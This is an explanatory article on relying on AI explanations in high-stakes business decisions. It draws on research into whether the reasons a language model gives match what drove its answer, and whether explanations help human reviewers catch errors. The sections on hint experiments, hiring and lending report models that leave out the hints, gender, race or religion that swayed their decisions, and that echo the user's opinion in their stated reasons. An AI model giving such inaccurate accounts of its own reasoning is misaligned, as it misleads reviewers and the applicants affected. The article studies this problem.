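# Relying on AI Explanations in High-Stakes Business Decisions: What to Delegate and What to Review

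## What does it mean to rely on an AI's explanation?

Banks, insurers, employers and investors use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, which applicant to interview, or what to pay on a claim. For a long time, most of these systems returned only a number. Systems that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give reasons in fluent prose, and the person who has to approve the decision reads them along with the recommendation. Researchers study whether these reasons describe what the system did and whether reading them helps people make better decisions.

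Suppose a small manufacturer asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's AI system recommends refusal. Under the recommendation, the credit manager who has to sign finds three well-written paragraphs of explanation. The reasons given are that cash flow has declined over four quarters, one customer brings in too much of the revenue, and the expansion plan assumes prices that the sector has not seen for years. The explanation is roughly what a good analyst would have written, and the manager signs.

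The refusal is the recommendation, the decision the system proposes, and the three paragraphs are the explanation, the reasons it offers. Either can be wrong when the other is right. The refusal may be correct even if the large customer had nothing to do with it, and it may be a mistake even if all three paragraphs are true, because the system weighed the facts badly. A manager who signs because the paragraphs are good is treating the explanation as evidence for the recommendation. The strength of that evidence depends on where the paragraphs came from.

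### The forms explanations take

Lenders have long used lists of weighted factors. A common way to compute the weights is SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, give the basic equation. SHAP starts from a baseline output φ₀ and assigns each of the m factors a signed amount, so that everything adds up to the model's output for this one applicant:

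f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

If the baseline risk of default is 15% and the model puts the manufacturer's risk at 40%, the amounts must add up to the 25-point difference. Existing debt might add 18 points, a short trading history 12, and good collateral might subtract 5.

Such weights describe only the model, not the borrower. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model on a public set of 32,581 consumer loan applications and found that an earlier default on the applicant's record ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs. Earlier defaults still mattered, because they had already lowered the applicant's internal loan grade, which the model relied on. A refusal letter based on those weights would omit the defaults, so it would mislead the applicant even though it described the model accurately.

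Few managers want to read a column of signed numbers, so firms turn to rationales, which a language model writes after the answer exists. The language model can put the computed weights into sentences, or it can read the case and compose its own reasons. Geng and colleagues tested both methods with three commercial language models on consumer loans. The models almost always kept the right top factors when they were given the ranking, but without it their own rankings generally matched the credit model's poorly. The finished paragraphs may look the same, and the credit manager cannot tell from the text which method produced them.

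A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a language model generates before its answer. Because it comes first, the trace can affect the answer, which a rationale written afterwards cannot. But the trace may not include everything that affected the answer. Many products show users a summary instead of the full trace, and the summary can leave out more.

The remaining form of explanation is a cited source, such as a link, a page of the accounts, or a clause of the lending policy. The manager can check the claim against the source, for example by opening the accounts to see whether one customer brings in most of the revenue. This check shows whether the claim is true, but not whether it contributed to the refusal.

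### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial supervisors, defines explainability as how far someone can explain a model's output to a human, and counts large language models among the systems that are often hard to explain. The definition leaves open whether the explanation has to be true of the model. Researchers on language systems distinguish faithful explanations, which reflect the factors that actually drove the output, from plausible ones, which readers find convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that people constantly confuse the two and that this is dangerous, because an explanation can have either quality without the other.

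Pratama and Tseng documented an explanation that was plausible but wrong, in a case uncomfortably close to the credit manager's. Their applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the chance of default at 94%. A language model was then given the main factors and whether each raised or lowered the risk. It wrote a tidy paragraph attributing the high risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture purpose. According to the weights, age, income and venture purpose had all lowered the risk. Loan size had raised it most, with nearly three times the weight of the next factor, but the paragraph didn't mention it. A single case with a language model that is tiny by current standards can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a model can get an explanation backwards even when the right answer is in the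 prompt.

A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. For example, a system trained on old loan files might have learned to mark down applications that arrive late at night. A faithful explanation would list the hour of submission as a factor. The manager would find this absurd, but the explanation would be very useful because it exposes a fault in the system.

An unfaithful explanation can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Good results among users therefore do not show that an explanation is faithful. A reader's judgement does not show this either, because someone who could tell by reading whether the reasons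 matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the reasons.

So if the three paragraphs seem right to the credit manager, the manager has learned only that they are plausible. Finding out whether they are faithful requires testing the system itself. In one such test, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models' accounts of how each factor affected their financial predictions agreed with SHAP for 25% to 57% of factors, where guessing would score 33%. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they propose that researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

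### Four outcomes and a worked example

However good the AI's explanation is, the manager eventually follows or rejects its recommendation, which may be right or wrong. Following a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its recommendation when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives this as a common definition but notes that the field has not settled on one.

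Two rates summarise a reviewer. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Take 100 yes-or-no loan decisions in which the AI is right 80 times:

| | Manager follows | Manager rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 (appropriate reliance; final decision right) | 4 (underreliance; final decision wrong) | 80 |
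| AI is wrong | 15 (overreliance; final decision wrong) | 5 (appropriate reliance; final decision right) | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The manager catches 5 of 20 errors, so d is 25%, and overturns 4 of 80 correct recommendations, so f is 5%. Each decision has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one gives the right one, and the bank ends up with 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions. If the manager had approved everything unread, the bank would have had 80.

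In general, if p is the share of recommendations that are right, final accuracy is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d, and the gain from review is (1 − p)d − pf. Here that is 5 points of errors caught minus 4 points of errors introduced. A hundred reviews have bought one extra correct decision, and one more mistaken override would have wiped it out. (Counting this way treats all errors as equal. A bank that loses far more on a bad loan than on a missed good one would weigh them differently.)

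*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time when it came without explanations and 37.7% of the time when it came with them, a difference well within chance. Both rates are higher than the imaginary credit manager's 25% detection rate, but people still let most of the errors through.

### Why agreement rates and trust surveys say little

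The manager in the worked example agrees with the AI 91% of the time, but that rate is compatible with a wide range of final accuracy. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) worked out the range that a given agreement rate allows. When people agree with the AI more often than it is right, accuracy is highest if every override hits an error and lowest if every override hits a correct recommendation. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the manager overrides 9 of 100 recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 71% to 89%. By the paper's formula, a reviewer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad, and overrides 9% of each, would reach 74.6%, which is worse than having no reviewer. A dashboard would show the same 91% agreement for this reviewer, and it would look healthy because a mostly good system is getting mostly agreement, with some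 pushback.

Firms report agreement because their logs already contain it. The detection rate is harder to measure because someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong. A lender who refuses a loan, for example, never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid.

Trust surveys have a different weakness. They measure an attitude, but reliance is something people do. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that neither requires the other. A manager with forty files to clear by Friday may follow a system without trusting it, and one who generally trusts it may still reject a particular recommendation. Trust and reliance are loosely related. In an experiment in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with AI advice. But this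 result only concerns agreement, and people can agree with wrong advice. Participants who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence; one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If a bank tried to raise its staff's trust scores, they could end up checking the AI's advice less.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found no agreed way to do so. Ten used the plain definitions above. Another ten used a stricter pair of measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and the other two measured whether the AI's influence on people was helpful or harmful. Schemmer and colleagues object that the plain definitions don't distinguish people the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake alone. They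 therefore record each person's answer before showing the advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps a correct first answer despite wrong advice. Relative AI reliance is the share in which the person drops a wrong first answer for correct advice. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

The difference matters for what a bank does next. Suppose the credit manager had noted a verdict on each of the 20 applications the AI got wrong before reading its explanations. If 8 of those verdicts were right and the manager kept 5 of them after reading, relative self-reliance is 63%. A colleague might have got all 20 right but changed 15 after reading the explanations, for a relative self-reliance of 25%. Both caught 5 of the AI's 20 errors, a detection rate of 25%. The manager needs to learn more about credit, while the colleague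 knows plenty but defers to the AI too easily.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on a task unrelated to lending, in which 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it most. Relative AI reliance was 30% without the highlighted words and 39% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely differed, at 72% and 69%. Average trust was also similar in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so the trust survey alone would have missed any change in reliance.

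A single score for appropriate reliance can also hide whether people catch wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people got no better at catching wrong advice. A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers stop errors has to look at d itself, alongside f.

### The arrangements a firm can choose from

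The credit manager reads every file with the AI's view already on the screen. The bank could have organised the work otherwise.

Under delegation with audit, the AI's output takes effect without a person checking it first. Staff later review a sample of outputs to estimate how often the system errs. Since nobody overrides individual outputs, d and f don't affect the result, and the bank gets the AI's own accuracy, 80% in the example. The audit can lead to changes in the system, but it comes too late to stop an individual refusal.

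The bank could instead use a rule to select which cases a person reviews, such as loans above a certain size or applications on which the system reports low confidence. Most outputs would then take effect without review. The choice of rule matters a great deal, because reviewers cannot catch errors in files they never receive.

Under the manager's current arrangement, a person reviews every case before the AI's output takes effect. This requires the most reading time of the three arrangements, and its benefit depends on the detection and false override rates.

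Finally, the manager could decide before seeing the AI's view, then compare and revise. The manager would have to make a full decision on every file, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their own first answer. But the bank would get the record that Schemmer's measures require. It could also apply the benchmark from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compares the joint result with the person alone, the AI alone, and the best decisions anyone could reach by combining what both knew. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, and 20 of the 22 used lay participants. In many real workplaces, nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's answer appears. Much of what researchers have measured about reliance therefore comes from people who have less expertise than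 the credit manager and work in a different order.

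## Do the reasons an AI gives match what drove its decision?

A language model can write fluent reasons for a decision it did not make. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models cases from hiring, lending, medicine and the law, told them the outcome of each, and asked only for a justification. When Veldanda then asked them to justify the opposite outcomes in the same cases, they did that too. The bank's system could have written the credit manager's three paragraphs in the same way.

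### Why the reasons and the causes can differ

Cheah, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe the problem with two equations. A model reads a prompt X and produces a decision Y and an explanation Z:

Y = f(X, U_Y)

Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

The U terms stand for influences that an outsider cannot observe, such as patterns in the training data, the model's general tendencies and the randomness in text generation. The explanation depends on the file and the decision, but it need not reflect U_Y, the hidden influences on the decision. A model trained on many credit reports can produce the reasons a lender would usually give for refusing this kind of file. If those reasons did not also drive the model's own decision, they explain only why another lender might have refused the loan.

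According to the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), asking a model for reasons can change its decision, and models sometimes give reasons that suit the user's apparent opinion or rest on invented facts. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit explanations of this kind. These tests are all limited because researchers cannot observe the causes of a decision directly in the model, so they infer them from how its decisions change when the input changes.

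### Incomplete and unsound explanations

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not influence it.

An experiment by Matton and colleagues (2025) on GPT-3.5, an old model, shows how an explanation can be incomplete. The researchers asked the model which of two applicants for a nursing job was more qualified, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age in 62% of the original trials and 72% of the swapped ones, but never cited gender.

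The explanation for refusing the manufacturer's loan could be incomplete, unsound, or both. It is incomplete if the hour of submission counted against the application and the explanation leaves that out. Part of it may be unsound if it cites the manufacturer's large customer, but the bank would have refused the loan even with revenue spread over fifty customers. The manager can't object to a factor the explanation omits, and the manufacturer might spend a year finding new customers because of an unsound reason, only to be refused again.

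### From planted hints to newer models

Researchers first showed that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drove its answer by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Some of their questions described people from different social groups. According to Veldanda's summary, the models' reasoning frequently justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in prompts for models that produce reasoning traces. They looked only at questions where the hint had moved the model to the hinted answer, and found that the models often failed to mention the hint.

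Luo and colleagues repeated the hint test with two small models from 2026 on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In a typical hint, the user said they liked one of the options. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned it about 23% of the time and Gemma-4-12B 12%, after a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. When the models were told to ignore the user's opinions, hints still changed some answers, but the models mentioned the hint in only 2% and 0% of those cases. Such an instruction can apparently remove the admission while leaving some of the influence in place.

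These experiments rely on crude hints, which now sway capable models only occasionally. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's wrong suggestion swayed frontier models on 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers then checked what the models reported when a suggestion did matter. Each model had to end its answer by naming any supplied information it had relied on, or by writing "none". The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer, then gave it at most once in four reruns without the suggestion.

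| Model | Credits the suggestion when it was influential | Credits it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini has the highest score in the middle column, but it credits the suggestion nearly as often when the suggestion made no difference, so users learn very little from the credit. Zhou and colleagues therefore average the share of influential suggestions a model credits with the share of non-influential ones it correctly leaves out. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. GPT-5.5 scores (55 + 77) / 2 = 66%, the best of the eleven frontier models they tested, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 54%.

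Lending is very different from trivia, but the same situation can come up in any office. Suppose the credit manager types "this one looks too risky to me" above the file and the system recommends refusal. The manager may take this for a second opinion when the system is only repeating the manager's view. Training can help. Zhou and colleagues raised one small model's score from 49% to 86% by correcting its final statements of what it had relied on. When they instead trained the same model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning trace, the acknowledgement did not carry over to the final answer the user reads, which scored 50%.

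### How much an explanation helps to predict the model

Hint experiments are designed to find failures, so they cannot show how much of an explanation is accurate. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoning that if an explanation reflects how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

The study used seven public datasets, turned into yes-or-no questions. Two are close to business decisions, which cover whether an employee will soon leave and how bank customers respond to a marketing campaign. The others cover income, heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of cases, for 7,000 pairs in all. Except in the moral dilemmas, each pair consisted of two real records that differed in at most two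 features.

One of 18 models answered the first case and explained its answer. Another model, the predictor, then guessed how the first model would answer the second case. It guessed once knowing only the first answer, and once after reading the explanation as well. Five different predictors took this role, and Mayne and colleagues averaged their results into a measure they call normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

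NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors guess right 70% of the time without explanations and 76% with them. The gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 30, so NSG is 0.06 / 0.30 = 20%. Explanations that allowed perfect prediction would score 100%, ones that didn't change accuracy would score 0%, and ones that made predictions worse would score below zero.

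All 18 models had an NSG above zero, from 11% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Explanations from GPT-5.2 raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1% (an NSG of 35%), and those from Claude Opus 4.5 raised it from 74.0% to 81.4% (28%). Size made a difference among the very small models, but there was no clear trend among the large commercial ones, and letting a model reason for longer barely helped. In a different kind of test, however, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were consistently better at naming an edit that would change their own answer.

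The same data show how often explanations mislead. For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, killing four men, and making it swerve, killing four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve, killing the four men.

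The explanations contain real information, enough in the better models to correct about a third of the predictors' mistakes. But a steady share of them are misleading, and nothing identifies which ones. If a 7% rate also applied to loan files, a manager who read forty explanations would see about three misleading ones.

Some of the information in these explanations isn't specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better, which suggests that a model has access to some information about itself that other models lack, but the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements, so close to nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another competent model would also have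 given.

The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12, partly because the weaker ones had predicted a different answer too often and the explanations corrected this. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a language model used as a predictor may solve the task itself and make little use of the explanation. On several of their datasets, predictors matched the other model more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the names of the possible answers. Mayne and colleagues subtract accuracy without the explanation, so this shortcut does not inflate their gains. But all their predictors were language models, and a credit manager might learn either more or less from an explanation than they did.

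The average also hides where explanations fail. Luo and colleagues computed NSG for questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer, 86 for Gemma-4-12B and 100 for Qwen3.5-9B. Gemma's explanations made predictions worse, with a score of −19%. Qwen's score was −8%, which could be due to chance. An explanation can be informative in ordinary cases and still mislead the reader when it omits what decided the answer, which is when the reader most needs the explanation.

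### Hiring and lending

Résumés reveal race and gender, so nobody has to plant a cue in a job application. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models identical résumés under different names and told them not to discriminate. The instruction worked in bare test prompts. They then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men.

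Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in any of the reasoning they examined. This included Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on the 63 résumés where its decision had changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. They suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer. Screening a résumé doesn't require such steps, so the model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision.

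Karvonen and Marks knew which factors to look for. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for them. A language model read a few sample files and proposed factors that might matter, and software then produced versions of each file with and without each factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model making the decisions cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They call such a factor a bias even if using it would be fair.

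The search covered seven models making hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. On 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 loans. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. The model refused one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the ratio. A loan officer who saw only one of these explanations could check the ratio against the file and find it correct.

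Six of the seven models did mention Spanish fluency in their reasoning when it affected their hiring decisions. The exception was QwQ-32B, which chose Spanish speakers for interviews 4 percentage points more often but mostly left Spanish out of its reasons.

The unmentioned factors don't always push the same way, so an employer can't simply correct for them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés written for Singapore, with names removed but languages, hobbies and volunteering left in. The models favoured markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries from matched résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%, though part of that gap came from adjectives the researchers had attached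 to each gender, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between generations of models.

Asking for reasons does not reliably make an AI's decisions fairer. Tan and colleagues found that asking for reasons may amplify bias. In one of Karvonen and Marks's set-ups, step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when they told the models to be highly selective.

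The wording of an explanation can also depend on who it is about. When Veldanda changed only a detail such as the person's name and kept the decision fixed, the length of the explanation changed by 30 words on average. A detail that nobody mentions can therefore shape the reasons as well as the decision. The average counts both increases and decreases in length, so it does not mean that one group always got the shorter explanation.

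Geng and colleagues recommend that lenders use language models only to put a credit model's computed weights into words, which someone can audit. A language model that makes the decision itself doesn't provide such weights, so the lender has to find out what affected the decision by changing details in the applicant's file and checking whether the decision changes.

### A test a firm can run

Asking the model whether it used a particular factor would be the easiest check, but it only produces another explanation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six frontier models tried to match written answers to their writers' ages. The researchers then revealed the correct matches and asked the models to explain their reasoning. Models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. But self-criticism did not indicate good judgement, since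 the model that described the bias most fluently was also the most subject to it.

A better test has two parts. First, the bank changes only the factor the explanation names and runs the file again. If the decision never changes across many such files, the explanation is probably unsound. Second, the bank changes a factor the explanation does not name. If the decision changes, the explanation is incomplete.

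Any edit to the input can change a language model's answer, so the test needs controls. Rastogi (2026) shows which ones in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small open models answered encyclopedia questions by choosing among candidates, such as films. Each model picked an answer, named a rival it had ruled out, and stated what the rival's profile lacked, such as the date of a director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to the rival's profile and asked again. As controls, Rastogi also repeated the question with nothing changed, with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length added to the rival's profile, and with each of the two sentences added to a profile the model had never mentioned.

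The results were mixed. In one group of three models, the missing fact moved the choice to the rival more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant in a second group of models, or in the first group when the questions had six options instead of four. The strongest result was that the same irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when Rastogi put it in the rival's profile than in the unmentioned one. Without that control, a researcher could easily have credited the stated reason with an effect that came from editing that part of the text.

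The bank might adapt the design by taking 200 refused applications whose explanations give reliance on one customer as the reason, and running five versions of each. These figures are invented.

| Version of the file | Refusals that become approvals |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 4 (2%) |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the paragraph on customers | 10 (5%) |
| Revenue spread over many customers | 70 (35%) |
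| File reference number changed | 6 (3%) |
| Submission moved from night to morning | 30 (15%) |

Spreading the revenue changes 35% of the refusals, compared with 5% for an irrelevant edit in the same place, so the stated reason affects the decisions. But moving the submission time changes 15%, compared with 3% for an equally trivial edit, and none of the explanations mentioned the time. The stated reason was sound, but the explanations were incomplete, and the bank could not have found this fault by reading them.

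The other 130 loans were still refused after the bank spread the revenue across customers, but this does not prove that the customer reason was unsound in those files. Poor cash flow alone might have been enough for a refusal. The bank can check by changing all the cited factors together. It should also make sure that the edited files describe companies that could exist, since a company cannot lose its main customer and keep the same contracts and deliveries. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing real records that differed slightly, and a bank with a large archive could do the same.

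The bank must use some judgement in choosing which unnamed factors to test, because the list is endless. If it tests twenty that have no effect and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, it should expect about one false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore required stronger evidence when they tested more factors.

Someone should also read a sample of the raw answers. An early version of Rastogi's software misread 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, recording the option the model had rejected as its choice. Uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four. Reading the answers can also reveal factual mistakes. About 32% of the specific complaints in that study were that a profile lacked something it actually contained. A loan officer can catch that kind of mistake by opening the file, without running an experiment.

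To check a single live application, the bank could borrow a method from Luo and colleagues. They used a second language model to delete everything from the question that the explanation had not cited, then asked again. If a refusal becomes an approval without the uncited facts, one of them probably mattered. Luo and colleagues also adopt the new answer as the final one, which forces the decision to fit the explanation. On the hinted questions, this raised the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation credited from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for the other. A lender should be more careful about adopting the new answer, because the deleted facts may include good evidence that the explanation omitted.

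The bank's findings apply only to the model it tested. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports a reversal between model generations, so a vendor's update could change what causes a refusal while the written explanation stays much the same.

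## Do explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes?

A credit manager has the AI's recommendation, its explanation and the applicant's documents, but rarely has test results on the AI's explanations. An explanation that describes the model badly might still help by pointing to a weakness in the accounts that the manager had overlooked, or by containing a mistake that casts doubt on a recommended refusal. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing people the same recommendations with and without them and counting how many wrong recommendations people reject.

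Such experiments can easily make explanations look more useful than they are. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most earlier studies reporting a benefit had used AI systems far more accurate than the people they advised. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even a bad argument. Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases where the AI and the people were about equally accurate, and found that explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations even when it was wrong.

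### Screening innovation proposals

The experiment closest to a manager's work took place at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Seventy-two of the screeners counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, funded it or reviewed for it. The screeners decided whether each entry was good enough for the next round, using a checklist of objective and subjective criteria. GPT-4, now an old model, had recommended passing or failing each entry. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with written reasons.

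The paper's conclusions have changed as it developed. The early draft mostly described how screeners behaved, and found that those with either kind of AI help failed entries 9 percentage points more often than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. On objective criteria, the reasons made no difference.

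In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covered 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI help made better decisions than those without it, but they did no better with written reasons than with the bare recommendation. In the latest version, bare recommendations improved decisions when judged against an independent expert benchmark, but recommendations with reasons did not, according to the abstract that TECHNIS, an innovation research group, published for a talk in November 2026. Screeners who read the reasons were especially likely to follow advice to reject, and so turned down many more entries that the experts would have kept.

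Both versions have the same number of evaluators and entries, so the change probably comes from how the researchers scored or analysed the decisions. In both versions, written reasons made people more likely to follow the recommendation but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendation alone. That finding is more secure than the newest claim, that written reasons cancel the benefit of the recommendation.

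*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), by the consultancy Okoone, summarizes the latest paper. Screeners who never saw GPT-4's verdict happened to agree with it 54% of the time. Those who saw it agreed about 75% of the time, with or without reasons, so the agreement rate barely reflects the effect of the reasons. The reasons also reduced the opposite error, advancing entries that the experts would have rejected. This added caution may suit a fraud team, but an investment fund that depends on a few unusual successes could lose a great deal from it.

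The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, so a "wrong" rejection here means one they disagreed with. Nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have worked.

Lane and colleagues found that screeners made fewer "productive overrides", or correct rejections of flawed advice, when they had reasons to read (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). They think the screeners relied on the text instead of doing their own checking. Similarly, in an eye-tracking study of hospital rostering, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' eyes away from the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Participants welcomed the explanations, and some said the explanations made them more ready to act on the advice, but the number of suggestions they accepted did not change significantly. Looking less at the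 evidence may therefore not be enough to change a decision.

### When readers cannot check the answer

The screeners at MIT Solve could read each entry for themselves, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted readers who could follow an argument but not verify its conclusion. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

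Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, reasons for the answer, or reasons both for and against the answer.

| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
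| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

These figures only partly support the paper's abstract, which concludes that traces and one-sided reasons make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right from wrong. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right ones by about 14. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. As a result, people who read traces judged correctly 60.4% of the time, exactly as often as people who read both sides.

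Palod and colleagues also report false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation, and somewhat lower among those who saw one-sided reasons (43.9%), traces (41.9%) or two-sided reasons (40.9%).

Two-sided reasons had the best detection rate, 53.1% against 45.8% for the answer alone. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the gap amounts to seven answers. The margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way, even if every judgement is treated as independent. People accepted more right answers when shown traces or one-sided reasons. That increase is the largest effect in the table, and it only just exceeds its margin of error.

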